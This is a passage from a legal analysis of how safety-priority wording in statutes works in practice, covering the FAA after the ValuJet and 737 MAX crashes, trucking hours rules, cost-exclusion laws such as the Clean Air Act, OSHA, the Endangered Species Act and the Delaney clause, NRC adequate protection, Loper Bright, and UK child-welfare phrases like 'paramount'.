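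In all four cases, the person or charity that CASA had restricted lost in the Federal Court. This is good evidence that section 9A protects a cautious regulator. The cases don't show whether the clause can correct a lax one, because none of them involved a passenger or resident using it to force CASA to be stricter.

### ValuJet and the American aviation mandate

The US Federal Aviation Act of 1958 created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and gave it a duty to promote the aviation industry as well as police it. The agency had to regulate air commerce in the way that best promoted "its development and safety", and a separate section directed it to encourage civil aviation. This made some sense when flying was a young industry, but by the 1990s critics regularly complained about the "dual mandate".

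On 11 May 1996 a fire broke out on ValuJet Flight 592 soon after it left Miami. The plane crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. ValuJet, a low-cost airline, had grown very quickly, and in February an internal FAA report had suggested making it prove again that it was fit to operate. Federico Peña, the Transportation Secretary, at first assured the public that the airline was safe. In June he asked Congress to make safety the FAA's single primary mission, and in October Congress amended the mandate through the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996.

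| Part of the mandate | Before October 1996 | After October 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest priority | None stated | Safety and security are "the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| Purpose of regulating air commerce | To promote "its development and safety", and national defence | To promote safety, and national defence |
| Civil aeronautics, as a matter in the public interest | Promoting, encouraging and developing it | Encouraging and developing it |
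| Separate duty of encouragement | Civil aeronautics and air commerce | Civil aeronautics and the safety of air commerce |

Congress therefore removed the word "promoting" and ranked safety first, but the FAA must still encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety, and didn't mean to change the agency's organisation or functions. The statute also weakens the ranking by listing safety's place as the highest priority among several matters that the FAA must "consider" as being in the public interest.

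The new wording might not have prevented the crash of Flight 592. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded in 1997 that the fire started in oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had packed improperly. It also blamed ValuJet for supervising the contractor poorly, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The board had recommended such protection in 1988, after an earlier fire, but the FAA rejected the idea in 1993 because it thought the benefits didn't justify the cost.

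Since 1981, presidential orders have required federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules, even if the agency has no duty to promote an industry. Some American safety laws bar regulators from considering cost, but the 1996 Act didn't. An FAA with the new mandate could therefore have made the same calculation about cargo holds. It might have given more weight to the lives at risk, but the Act didn't specify how much. The agency ordered the equipment in 1998, though by then the crash had made the rule much easier to justify.

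The 1996 amendment that removed the FAA's formal duty to promote air commerce also did not distance the agency from airlines. In the following decade, the FAA ran a "customer service" programme that counted the airlines it regulated among its customers. In 2008 Congress heard that an FAA supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying dozens of aircraft that had missed inspections for cracks, and the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the agency's overly close relationship with the airline.

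### The Boeing 737 MAX inquiries

The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, was a harder test of the new mandate. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Both times, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings.

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to private companies. Boeing employees did much of this work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them. The FAA could hardly have employed enough specialists to check every part itself. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded that the delegation system was generally effective, but other inquiries were much more critical of how it had worked on the 737 MAX.

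The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019. It found that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it properly, partly because Boeing's documents didn't present the system as a whole. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff to oversee roughly 1,500 people in the company's delegated organisation. The panel also saw signs that some of those people were under undue pressure.

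In September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest a discount of $1m per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees who represented the FAA said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Several of these representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a failure of MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, with results the pilot considered catastrophic, but none of them told the FAA.

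Changing the mandate couldn't have solved that problem, because officials can't give priority to a danger they don't know about. A safety-first duty on the FAA also couldn't have removed commercial pressure on employees whose pay and promotion depended on Boeing. In October 2018, weeks before the first crash, Congress passed an Act that pushed the FAA to delegate more fully. A legislature can put safety first in a mandate and still weaken that priority through the procedures and budget it gives the regulator.

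The ranking was more likely to make a difference where the FAA did know about a danger. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables. After the Lion Air crash, the agency estimated that without a correction the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It told airlines to remind pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian crash came about three months after that estimate.

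The FAA could argue that it put safety first, because it believed the warning to pilots would control the risk until the software was ready. Its mandate allowed that judgement. A safety floor that required the agency to ground any aircraft above a fixed level of estimated risk would have given it less discretion.

Congress responded to the inquiries by changing procedures. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf at a manufacturer, penalizes interference with those employees' work, and requires manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems such as MCAS. These provisions address what went wrong more directly than another statement that safety is the highest priority would have.

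### "The highest priority" and truck drivers' health

American truck-safety law has a more strongly worded priority clause. When Congress created the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) in 1999, it required the agency to "consider the assignment and maintenance of safety as the highest priority", and added that Congress was dedicated to "the highest degree of safety" in the industry. But the verb is "consider", as in the aviation statute, and the agency must also consider the costs and benefits of its rules on how drivers and trucks operate.

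In 2003 the FMCSA changed the limits on truckers' working hours. They could drive for 11 hours between rest periods instead of 10, but had to take at least 10 hours off instead of 8. A driver who took 34 hours off in a row could start a new weekly count of working hours. The campaign group Public Citizen and others challenged the rule, arguing that it would put more tired drivers on the road.

In *Public Citizen v FMCSA* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the whole rule because the agency hadn't discussed how driving affects drivers' health when it made the rule. The court based this on a separate section of the law, not on the agency's duty to put safety first. That section requires the regulations to ensure, "at a minimum", that driving doesn't have a "deleterious effect on the physical condition" of drivers. The FMCSA's lawyers argued that the agency had considered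 drivers' health as part of considering safety. The judges said that a sick driver's effect on road safety is different from the effect of long driving hours on the driver's health.

That omission was enough to decide the case. The court also expressed serious doubts about several other parts of the rule, including the longer driving limit. It criticised the agency for assuming, in effect, that a driver was no more likely to crash after ten hours of driving than when starting to drive after ten hours of rest. These comments would have helped a challenge based on safety, but the court didn't base its decision on them.

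The specific health duty was easier to enforce than the general priority because the judges only had to check whether the agency had addressed a particular subject. To apply the "highest priority" clause, they would have had to decide how many extra crashes a cheaper or more flexible rule could justify, which the clause doesn't specify. But even under the health duty, the court only required the agency to consider drivers' health. It didn't find that the rule damaged their health.

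Within about ten weeks of the ruling, Congress put the rule back into force for up to a year while the FMCSA wrote a replacement. The agency's 2005 version discussed drivers' health at length and kept both the 11-hour limit and the 34-hour restart. In 2007 the same court struck down those two provisions because the agency hadn't properly disclosed and explained its methods, and the FMCSA reinstated them within months. Public Citizen challenged the 11-hour limit again, but the court upheld it in 2013.

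## United States laws that keep cost out of the safety decision

In *Public Citizen v FMCSA*, the judges found a duty to consider one named subject easier to enforce than a general instruction to put safety first. Some American statutes make enforcement easier still by barring the agency from considering cost. A judge then only has to decide whether the agency considered cost, not how much weight it should have given safety. Courts have readily enforced these laws, but Congress later loosened the two strictest.

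### Air quality limits based on health alone

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common air pollutants. Under section 109(b)(1), the limits must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the EPA revised its limits for ozone and fine particles. Trucking firms, other businesses and three states sued, arguing among other things that the agency should have considered the cost of meeting them.

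All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001). Justice Scalia wrote that the agency must find the highest concentration of a pollutant that public health can tolerate, lower that figure to leave a margin of safety, and set the limit there, without considering cost at any step.

The challengers' best point was that a very strict limit could damage health by closing whole industries and impoverishing the people who depend on them. Scalia called this "unquestionably" true, but he reasoned that Congress had known about the problem and dealt with it elsewhere, for example by letting the EPA waive a deadline for a plant whose continued operation was essential to public health. Other sections of the Act expressly told the agency to consider cost, and he did not believe Congress would have granted such an important power through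 modest words such as "requisite".

The Act therefore rules out considering cost when setting the target, but allows states to consider it when planning how to meet the target. The states decide which factories and other sources must cut their emissions, which would be hard to do sensibly without comparing costs.

Excluding cost doesn't settle how strict the limit should be. The challengers pointed out that ozone and fine particles do some harm at any concentration above zero, so the health evidence doesn't establish an obvious limit. They argued that this gave the EPA legislative power, which the Constitution reserves to Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that Congress doesn't have to specify how much harm is too much, and read "requisite" as meaning sufficient but not more than necessary. An official choosing between two ozone limits could still secretly consider cost and justify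 the choice on health grounds alone. The Court said in a footnote that proof of this would be grounds for striking down the standard, but outsiders will rarely have that proof.

Cost can also affect when a standard is set. In September 2011 President Obama asked the EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone limit, partly to reduce regulatory burdens while the economy recovered. The agency had been reconsidering the limit ahead of its regular five-year review, so he could postpone the change without claiming that cost justified a weaker standard. The EPA tightened the limit in 2015. A drafter who excludes cost from a standard should therefore give the regulator a deadline for setting it.

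### Cotton dust and the meaning of "feasible"

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 allows cost to be considered only in deciding what is feasible. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits workers' exposure to a toxic substance, section 6(b)(5) requires it to choose the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no employee will suffer material impairment of health.

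Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, a disease that can leave people too breathless to work. By one estimate, at least 35,000 current and former cotton mill workers, about one in twelve, had its most disabling form. In 1978 OSHA replaced a general limit of 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre of air with stricter limits, the lowest of which was 200 for making yarn. OSHA estimated that complying would cost the industry $656.5m. The manufacturers argued that the agency had to show a reasonable relationship between that cost and the benefit to workers.

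In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration did not have to weigh costs against benefits when it limited workers' exposure to toxic substances. The law required the agency to protect workers as far as "feasible", which Justice Brennan, using the dictionary, read as "capable of being done". He wrote that Congress had already done the balancing by placing workers' health above everything except what would make protecting it unachievable. In his example, if weighing costs and benefits pointed to a limit of 1,000 micrograms but the industry could meet 500, the agency would have to choose 500.

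The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' appeals, held in 1976 that "economically feasible" meant weighing all the costs and benefits. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), it recognised that the Supreme Court's reading ruled out such weighing.

The standard still left many workers at risk. OSHA's own data suggested that nearly 13% of employees would develop at least mild byssinosis at 200 micrograms. The unions wanted 100, but the agency thought the industry was not technically capable of meeting that limit, and it set the limit for weaving at 750. The industry's economic capability also matters. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that Congress apparently did not mean to protect employees "by putting their employers out of business". Lower courts have applied this to the industry as a whole, so a standard may be feasible even if some weaker firms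 close.

This wording suits a hazard that an industry broadly knows how to control, but it makes protection depend on what the industry can do and afford. Workers in a poor industry may get less protection than workers who face the same danger in a rich one. The companies also usually hold the best evidence of what is possible. If nobody yet knows how to make an activity safe, "to the extent feasible" lets it continue with whatever precautions exist, while a safety floor would stop it.

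### The dam that the snail darter stopped

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 required every federal agency to take the action necessary to "insure" that whatever it authorised, funded or carried out would "not jeopardize the continued existence" of an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat. The Act did not limit this duty to what was feasible.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 a zoologist found a previously unknown three-inch fish there, the snail darter. The Interior Secretary listed it as endangered in 1975 and concluded that the reservoir would destroy its only known habitat. By then the dam was nearly finished, and Congress eventually spent more than $100m on it.

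In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Endangered Species Act barred the Authority from completing the Tellico Dam, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress meant to halt the trend towards extinction "whatever the cost". He refused to weigh the money against the fish, because Congress regarded the value of a species as incalculable and judges had no authority to make "fine utilitarian calculations".

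Apart from the plain words of section 7, his strongest evidence was a qualification that Congress had left out. A 1966 Act had required agencies to protect habitats only "insofar as is practicable and consistent with" their primary purposes, and nearly every bill introduced in 1973 contained a similar reservation. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, warned that such a phrase might allow an agency's other purposes to prevail in every conflict, and the final Act omitted it. American judges have since become more wary of relying on a law's drafting history, but a drafter who removes a qualification should still put the reason on record.

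Congress also kept funding the dam after it learned about the fish, and the Authority argued that this exempted the dam. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a spending law doesn't repeal another statute without saying so, because legislators who vote for it may assume that agencies will spend the money lawfully. That rule would help any safety regulator trying to stop a project that its own government was funding.

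Justice Powell, dissenting, thought it absurd to abandon a finished dam for a small fish. He would have read "actions" to cover only projects that an agency had not yet decided on. His reading fits the statute's wording less well than the majority's, but many members of Congress agreed that the result was absurd.

### The exemption committee, from 1978 to the Gulf of Mexico

On 19 July 1978, five weeks after the judgment, the Senate voted 94 to 3 for an exemption procedure, which became law that November. The law created the Endangered Species Committee, made up mostly of senior federal officials. Journalists call it the "God Squad" because it can allow a project that may wipe out a species. To do so, at least five members must ordinarily find, among other things, that the project has no reasonable alternative and that its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would conserve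 the species.

In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, partly because the dam's benefits didn't justify even the cost of finishing it. An impartial weighing of cost would therefore have protected the snail darter. The fish's supporters lost because the dam had powerful supporters in Congress, which overrode the decision in September with a sentence in a spending bill that exempted the dam by name. The fish survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers. They later found more populations, and the government took it off the endangered list in 2022.

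The committee then met so rarely that the ordinary exemption process did little to weaken section 7. But the 1978 law also contains section 7(j), which nobody used for 48 years. Under it, the committee "shall" grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security.

On 31 March 2026 the committee used it to exempt all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico that two federal offshore agencies oversee. Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil And Gas Operations*, a law firm's briefing, describes this as the first application from the defence secretary that the committee had considered. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that environmental lawsuits threatened the country's energy supply. The committee voted unanimously, and members said his request obliged them to agree (Reuters' *Gulf Drillers Win Exemption From Species Law*, 2026).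 The meeting lasted 17 minutes (Texas Observer's *How Trump's 'God Squad' Could Devastate Endangered Species Along Texas' Gulf Coast*). Earlier meetings had followed months of public notice (KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'*, 2026).

About 50 Rice's whales remain, all of them in the Gulf. Pat Parenteau, a law professor who helped write the exemption provision, said that in some cases an exemption "would actually result in the extinction of a species" (Nilsen (2026), in *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*). An Earthjustice lawyer told the Texas Observer that the Act had never stopped drilling in the Gulf, so the exemption would save companies money without producing more oil. Hegseth countered that the lawsuits made it impossible for companies to plan and invest. Conservation groups have sued over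 the exemption. In June a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the government's 2025 analysis of Gulf drilling because the exemption had made the case moot (Farah (2026), in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after 'God Squad'*).

The ordinary route to an exemption requires several officials to make difficult findings about one project. The national security route depends on one minister, requires no test of alternatives or benefits, and can evidently cover an industry across a whole sea. Anyone assessing a safety law should therefore read its widest exemption first. A drafter who needs an emergency exemption could limit it to a named activity, make it expire after a few months, and let a court review the minister's evidence.

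### The Delaney clause and very small cancer risks

The Delaney clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958, is as strict as section 7 was. Under the clause, "no additive shall be deemed to be safe" once evidence shows that it causes cancer in people or animals. James Delaney, the congressman behind it, was reacting partly to the approval of small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. Scientists told Congress they couldn't identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, so a ban was the only sure protection.

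By the 1980s scientists could detect and estimate far smaller risks. *Public Citizen v Young* (1987) concerned a similar clause for colourings. The government had estimated that one dye would give cancer to at most one person in 19 billion, but the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) held that the dye was unlawful.

The EPA tried to avoid the same result for pesticides. In 1988 it listed benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin as carcinogens but continued to allow their residues in certain processed foods, because it considered the risk too small to matter. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court on the west coast, set that decision aside in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) because the law left the agency no discretion once it had found that a substance caused cancer.

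The EPA had a fairly good policy argument. Another provision allowed a carcinogenic residue in processed food if it was no more concentrated than the law permitted in the raw crop. A weak carcinogen that became concentrated when a factory dried grapes into raisins could therefore be illegal, while a stronger one that didn't concentrate stayed on sale. The National Academy of Sciences had described this paradox in 1987. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged the criticism but held that only Congress could change the scheme. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the EPA issued a revised order in 1993 (Federal Register, 1994).

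Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act in 1996, with a unanimous vote in the House. The act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and set one test for raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure. The EPA must normally add a tenfold margin of safety for children. The new test is looser than the old one for carcinogens in processed food but stricter for many residues on raw crops, where the agency had given more weight to the needs of agriculture.

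A court has enforced the new test against the EPA. For years the agency left its approvals of the insecticide chlorpyrifos in place while it studied evidence that the chemical harmed children's brains. In *League of United Latin Am. Citizens v. Regan* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ordered the EPA either to modify the approvals and find them safe or to revoke them, because the statute lets it keep an approval only if it has found the approval safe. The EPA revoked them all, but in 2023 another appeals court struck down the revocation because the agency hadn't properly considered keeping the approvals for eleven crops.

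### Does absolute wording survive politically?

Congress treated these four laws very differently.

| Operative words | Year | Where cost could still count | Later change to the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "requisite to protect the public health" | 1970 | Deadlines and state plans | None |
| "to the extent feasible" | 1970 | What the industry can do and survive | None |
| "do not jeopardize the continued existence" | 1973 | Nowhere, for a federal project | Exemption committee after five years |
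| "no additive shall be deemed to be safe" | 1958 | Pesticide residues within the raw-crop limit | Pesticides removed after 38 years |

The two wordings that survived intact both give people who would bear the cost another place to argue about it. That is a plausible reason they survived, but four laws are too few to prove it, and well-organised public health groups have also defended the air quality wording. By contrast, the Endangered Species Act gave the dam's supporters no lawful way to argue about cost, so they went to Congress.

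Even the Delaney clause has survived for other additives. When the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban saccharin in 1977 after tests on rats, Congress blocked the ban within months because millions of people used the sweetener, but it did so only for saccharin and left the clause unchanged. In January 2025 the agency used the version of the clause that covers colourings to withdraw its approval of the dye Red No. 3, although it thought the dye caused cancer in rats through a process that does not occur in humans. An absolute rule seems to last as long as it rarely stops something that voters or powerful politicians badly want.

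Officials can also weaken an absolute rule without changing its text. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li, of the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, examined more than 88,000 consultations under section 7 between 2008 and 2015 and found that none had stopped a project or forced major changes to it. Developers often adjust their plans early, which is a success for the law. But officials also have a reason to avoid a finding of jeopardy when it could halt a popular project.

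### The benzene case: proving a significant risk first

A statute that excludes cost can still leave the regulator unable to act if a court first requires too much evidence of danger. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million of air to one. It had little evidence about cancer at such low exposures, and relied on a general policy that no level of exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so the limit should be as low as the industry could feasibly achieve.

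In *Industrial Union Department v American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens's lead opinion, which didn't have a majority for all its reasoning, relied on the Act's general definition of a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He held that "safe" doesn't mean free of risk. Before OSHA could regulate, it had to find that existing conditions posed a significant risk and that a new standard could reduce it.

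Stevens wrote that nobody could call a risk significant if the chance of dying of cancer from a glass of chlorinated water were one in a billion. But if regularly inhaling petrol vapour would kill one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well call that risk significant. He left the agency to judge the risks in between, and it could make cautious assumptions without anything close to scientific certainty.

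OSHA stopped automatically setting limits for carcinogens at the lowest feasible level. The cotton dust rule passed the new test because the agency had a study showing that 25% of mill workers developed at least mild byssinosis at 500 micrograms. The U.S. Supreme Court found it "difficult to imagine what else the agency could do". For benzene, OSHA gathered evidence and reissued the one-part limit in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

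The requirement is reasonable in principle, because an agency that may regulate any risk, however tiny, can impose large costs for almost no benefit, as the clause on food dyes did. But it is easier to meet for familiar hazards. The cotton industry had already injured enough people for researchers to draw a curve relating dose to disease, while a regulator of a new technology may have only laboratory tests and expert judgement. A drafter can address this by defining the risk that justifies action and stating what kinds of evidence are enough to show it, including evidence from before anyone has been hurt.

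### Why "appropriate" brings cost back in

In the cotton dust case, Brennan conceded that another phrase in the same definition, "reasonably necessary or appropriate", might involve some balancing of cost and benefit if read alone. He relied instead on section 6(b)(5), which was more specific. In a later case, the agency had no specific provision to protect it, and the decision depended on the word "appropriate".

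The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants only if it found, after studying the danger to public health, that regulation was "appropriate and necessary". The agency made that finding without considering cost. It later estimated that the rules would cost $9.6bn a year, while the quantifiable benefits of cutting those toxic pollutants were only $4m to $6m. It expected tens of billions of dollars in other benefits because the same equipment would also remove fine particles.

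In *Michigan v EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held five to four that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. Scalia wrote this opinion too, and distinguished *Whitman* by the statutory wording. "Requisite to protect the public health" described a health test, whereas "appropriate" was a broad term that naturally covered every relevant factor, including cost. He didn't require a formal calculation that put every benefit in dollars. Justice Kagan, dissenting, replied that the EPA had considered cost carefully when it set the limits, and she thought that was soon enough.

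Her argument about how the agency worked is persuasive, but a drafter has to plan for the majority's reading. Under that reading, "appropriate" gives a company grounds to sue if a safety regulator hasn't considered cost, even though the word seems to give the regulator useful freedom. The judgment caused little delay, because the rules stayed in force while the EPA made a new finding and most plants had already complied. A regulator using a new power for the first time might face a longer delay.

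### Two tiers of nuclear safety

Nuclear law bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from considering cost when it decides whether a reactor is safe enough to license, but lets it consider cost when it requires more than that. Section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" before licensing it. Another section lets the NRC impose further requirements to "minimize danger to life or property".

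The dispute was about backfits, which are changes the Commission orders in the design, equipment or operation of plants it has already licensed. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the original rule allowed a backfit that would substantially increase safety, and a 1985 revision also required the backfit's benefits to justify its cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the Act never allowed the Commission to consider cost when ordering a backfit.

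In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted part of the group's argument. It held that the Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires or when it makes a plant provide that protection. Once a plant is adequately safe, the Commission may order further improvements and may consider their cost. The court struck down the entire 1985 rule because the rule didn't clearly separate these two situations.

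Suppose engineers discover that a flood could disable a reactor's cooling pumps, and the Commission concludes that the plant no longer provides adequate protection. A flood wall would cost $200m and prevent expected harm worth $50m (all figures here are invented). The Commission must require the wall or another measure that restores adequate protection, and if the owner can't pay, the plant has to close. The Commission then considers requiring a $40m spare generator. It can order the generator if that would substantially improve safety and prevent $60m of harm, but the owner can refuse if it would prevent only $25m.

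Under the amended rule of 1988, the Commission does not consider cost when it ensures, defines or redefines adequate protection, or when it makes a plant comply with existing requirements (NRC). The court upheld the rule in 1989 because the Commission had dealt with the ambiguities in the earlier version (Environmental Law Reporter, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*). The campaigners also complained that nobody had defined "adequate protection", but the judges allowed the Commission to define it case by case.

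Because "adequate protection" is undefined, the most important decision may be which tier a measure belongs to. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the Commission ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of power and cooling. It classified this as necessary for adequate protection, so the cost didn't matter. Its staff also recommended filters to trap radioactive material if operators had to vent a damaged reactor of the same general type as Fukushima's. They put the filters in the second tier. The calculated benefits didn't cover the cost, but the staff argued that other advantages made up the difference. The Commission never required the filters. A commission that wanted to spare the industry expense could lawfully define adequate protection narrowly and put everything else in the second tier.

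The model is still the best of those discussed here for a regulator that has to let an industry operate. It lets companies argue about cost without letting that argument lower the minimum level of safety. It has also survived politically, since the 2024 law that told the Commission to add efficiency to its mission statement left the adequate protection standard in place. A drafter could strengthen the model by defining the first tier in the statute, or by requiring the regulator to publish a definition and explain in writing why it places a measure in the second tier.

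### Unclear words after *Loper Bright*

Until recently, an American agency had a further advantage when its statute was unclear. Under *Chevron v Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous provision, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo* (2024), a case about herring boat owners who objected to paying for government observers on board under a statute that didn't make clear who should pay. Chief Justice Roberts held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, especially if it is consistent and dates from soon after the law passed, but they don't have to follow it.

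The main rulings in this section are fairly secure. *Loper Bright* did not reopen earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*, and the judges in the air, cotton dust, dam and additive cases thought the statutes clear enough to enforce without deference. *Loper Bright* matters more for new statutes, which no court has yet interpreted. If a law requires a company to prevent "serious harm" and the regulator reads that to include a risk that has never materialised, the company can ask a judge for a narrower reading, and the judge no longer has to defer to the regulator.

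The loss of deference can also protect safety. In *Les v Reilly* the agency wanted to weaken the statute, and under *Chevron* a lax regulator could sometimes do that by exploiting an ambiguous word. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, which makes them a better check on such a regulator. Drafters who worry more about a future government neglecting safety than about judges obstructing it may be content with the new rule, if they write the protection clearly.

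Under Roberts's opinion, Congress can still deliberately give an agency discretion. A statute can authorise the agency to define a particular term or fill in the details of a scheme, or it can use a flexible word such as "appropriate", which was one of his examples. After *Michigan v EPA*, "appropriate" is a risky word for a safety law, because it also requires the regulator to consider cost. A safer statute would expressly authorise the regulator to define a term such as "unacceptable risk" by rule. It would also list the factors the regulator must consider and state that cost is not one of them.

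Such a delegation still needs some guidance from Congress. Justice Rehnquist thought that "to the extent feasible" was unconstitutional because it left the hard choice between lives and money to an agency. *Whitman* notes that even he would have accepted the provision if it had not let the agency consider cost, so clearly excluding cost may make a broad delegation easier to defend.

*Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes. Courts still review an agency's findings of fact and technical predictions much more leniently, so the drafter can have Congress settle the legal meaning and leave the regulator a factual question. If the statute tells the regulator to halt "dangerous" plants, a judge would have to decide what "dangerous" means. If it requires a halt whenever the regulator finds, on the available evidence, that a plant's yearly risk of a major accident exceeds 1 in 10,000, the owner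 mostly has to challenge the evidence, and judges are more reluctant to overrule the regulator on that.

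## Conservation and child welfare law: "paramount", "primary" and "greater weight" in court

A drafter who worries about how judges will read a new phrase can borrow one they have already interpreted. British courts have most often had to rank one goal above others in disputes about children and about protected landscapes and buildings. The phrases in those laws sound alike, but only "paramount" makes the favoured goal decide the case.

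### "Paramount": the child's welfare decides

Under section 1 of the *Children Act 1989*, when a court decides any question about a child's upbringing, the child's welfare "shall be the court's paramount consideration". The leading explanation of "paramount" comes from the House of Lords' decision in *J v C* (1969), made under a 1925 Act that called welfare the "first and paramount" consideration.

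The case concerned a ten-year-old boy whose Spanish parents had come to England in 1957 to work as domestic servants. His mother had tuberculosis when he was born, so an English couple took him in at four days old. He later rejoined his parents and moved with them to Madrid, where they lived in near-slum conditions and his health quickly got worse. In 1961 they asked the English couple to take him back. Two years later the foster mother wrote them a tactless letter about how English he had become, and they asked for his return.

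A judge left the boy with the foster parents, but ordered them to bring him up as a Catholic who knew his parents and their language. The Court of Appeal agreed, and the House of Lords dismissed the parents' appeal. The parents had been separated from their son more by poverty and illness than by any fault of their own. Lord MacDermott explained that the child's welfare is paramount because it "rules upon or determines the course to be followed". The parents' wishes and their tie to the boy still mattered, but only insofar as they affected what was best for him.

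Courts have kept this strict rule workable partly by limiting the questions it covers. In *S v McC; W v W* (1972), the House of Lords held that blood tests to establish a child's paternity were not a matter of upbringing, so the child's interests were not paramount, even though a finding of illegitimacy might well have harmed them.

### "First" and "primary" considerations can lose

Divorce law uses a weaker phrase. When a court divides money and property between spouses, the Matrimonial Causes Act 1973 requires it to consider all the circumstances, "first consideration being given" to the welfare of any child of the family under 18. The Court of Appeal settled the meaning of "first" in *Suter v Suter* (1986).

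Mrs Suter had kept the family home and the care of two children. Her lover, a 21-year-old dockyard labourer, slept there almost every night but contributed nothing, while paying his mother £12 a week for a room he no longer slept in. A registrar (a junior judge) ordered Mr Suter to pay his former wife £100 a month so that she could cover the mortgage and keep the children housed. The registrar thought ordinary people would find this unjust.

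The Court of Appeal held that the registrar, and the judge who upheld his order, had wrongly treated the children's welfare as paramount. "First" meant that welfare was of first importance and that the court had to bear it in mind throughout. If Parliament had wanted welfare to override everything else, it "would have said so". The court therefore looked for a result that was fair between husband and wife. It decided that the wife's lover could afford about £12 a week, and it cut her maintenance to £1 a year. The husband still had to pay £200 a month for the children.

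The judges saw no reason to expect the children to lose their home. But the children's security now depended partly on a young man who might leave, and a court that put their welfare above everything else might have kept the husband's payments as insurance. Because the children's welfare was only the "first" consideration, the judges could leave them with a small risk to be fair to an adult. A regulator whose "first consideration" was safety could likewise accept a small risk to the public to be fair to a company.

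The phrase "a primary consideration" comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which applies it to the child's best interests in all actions concerning children. In *ZH (Tanzania) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), a Supreme Court case, the government wanted to remove a Tanzanian woman who had made three failed asylum claims, two of them under false identities. Her children, aged 12 and 9, were British, had lived in Britain all their lives, and would in practice have to leave with her.

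The children's barrister argued that the Children Act might apply, which would have made their welfare paramount. Lady Hale disagreed. She distinguished decisions about upbringing, such as whom a child should live with, from decisions that affect a child less directly, such as where a parent may live. She also held that "a primary consideration" is weaker than "the primary consideration", and weaker still than "the paramount consideration".

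Officials must first identify what the child's best interests require. They then ask whether any other consideration, or several together, outweighs those interests, and they may not start by treating another consideration as inherently more important. The Australian aviation clause that makes safety "the most important consideration" has the same weakness, because other considerations can combine to outweigh safety. Lord Kerr said the child's interests must rank above every other factor, but he agreed that they don't always prevail. Lawyers can easily lose these distinctions. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* summarises the court as giving the children's interests "paramount weight", although Lady Hale had refused to call them paramount.

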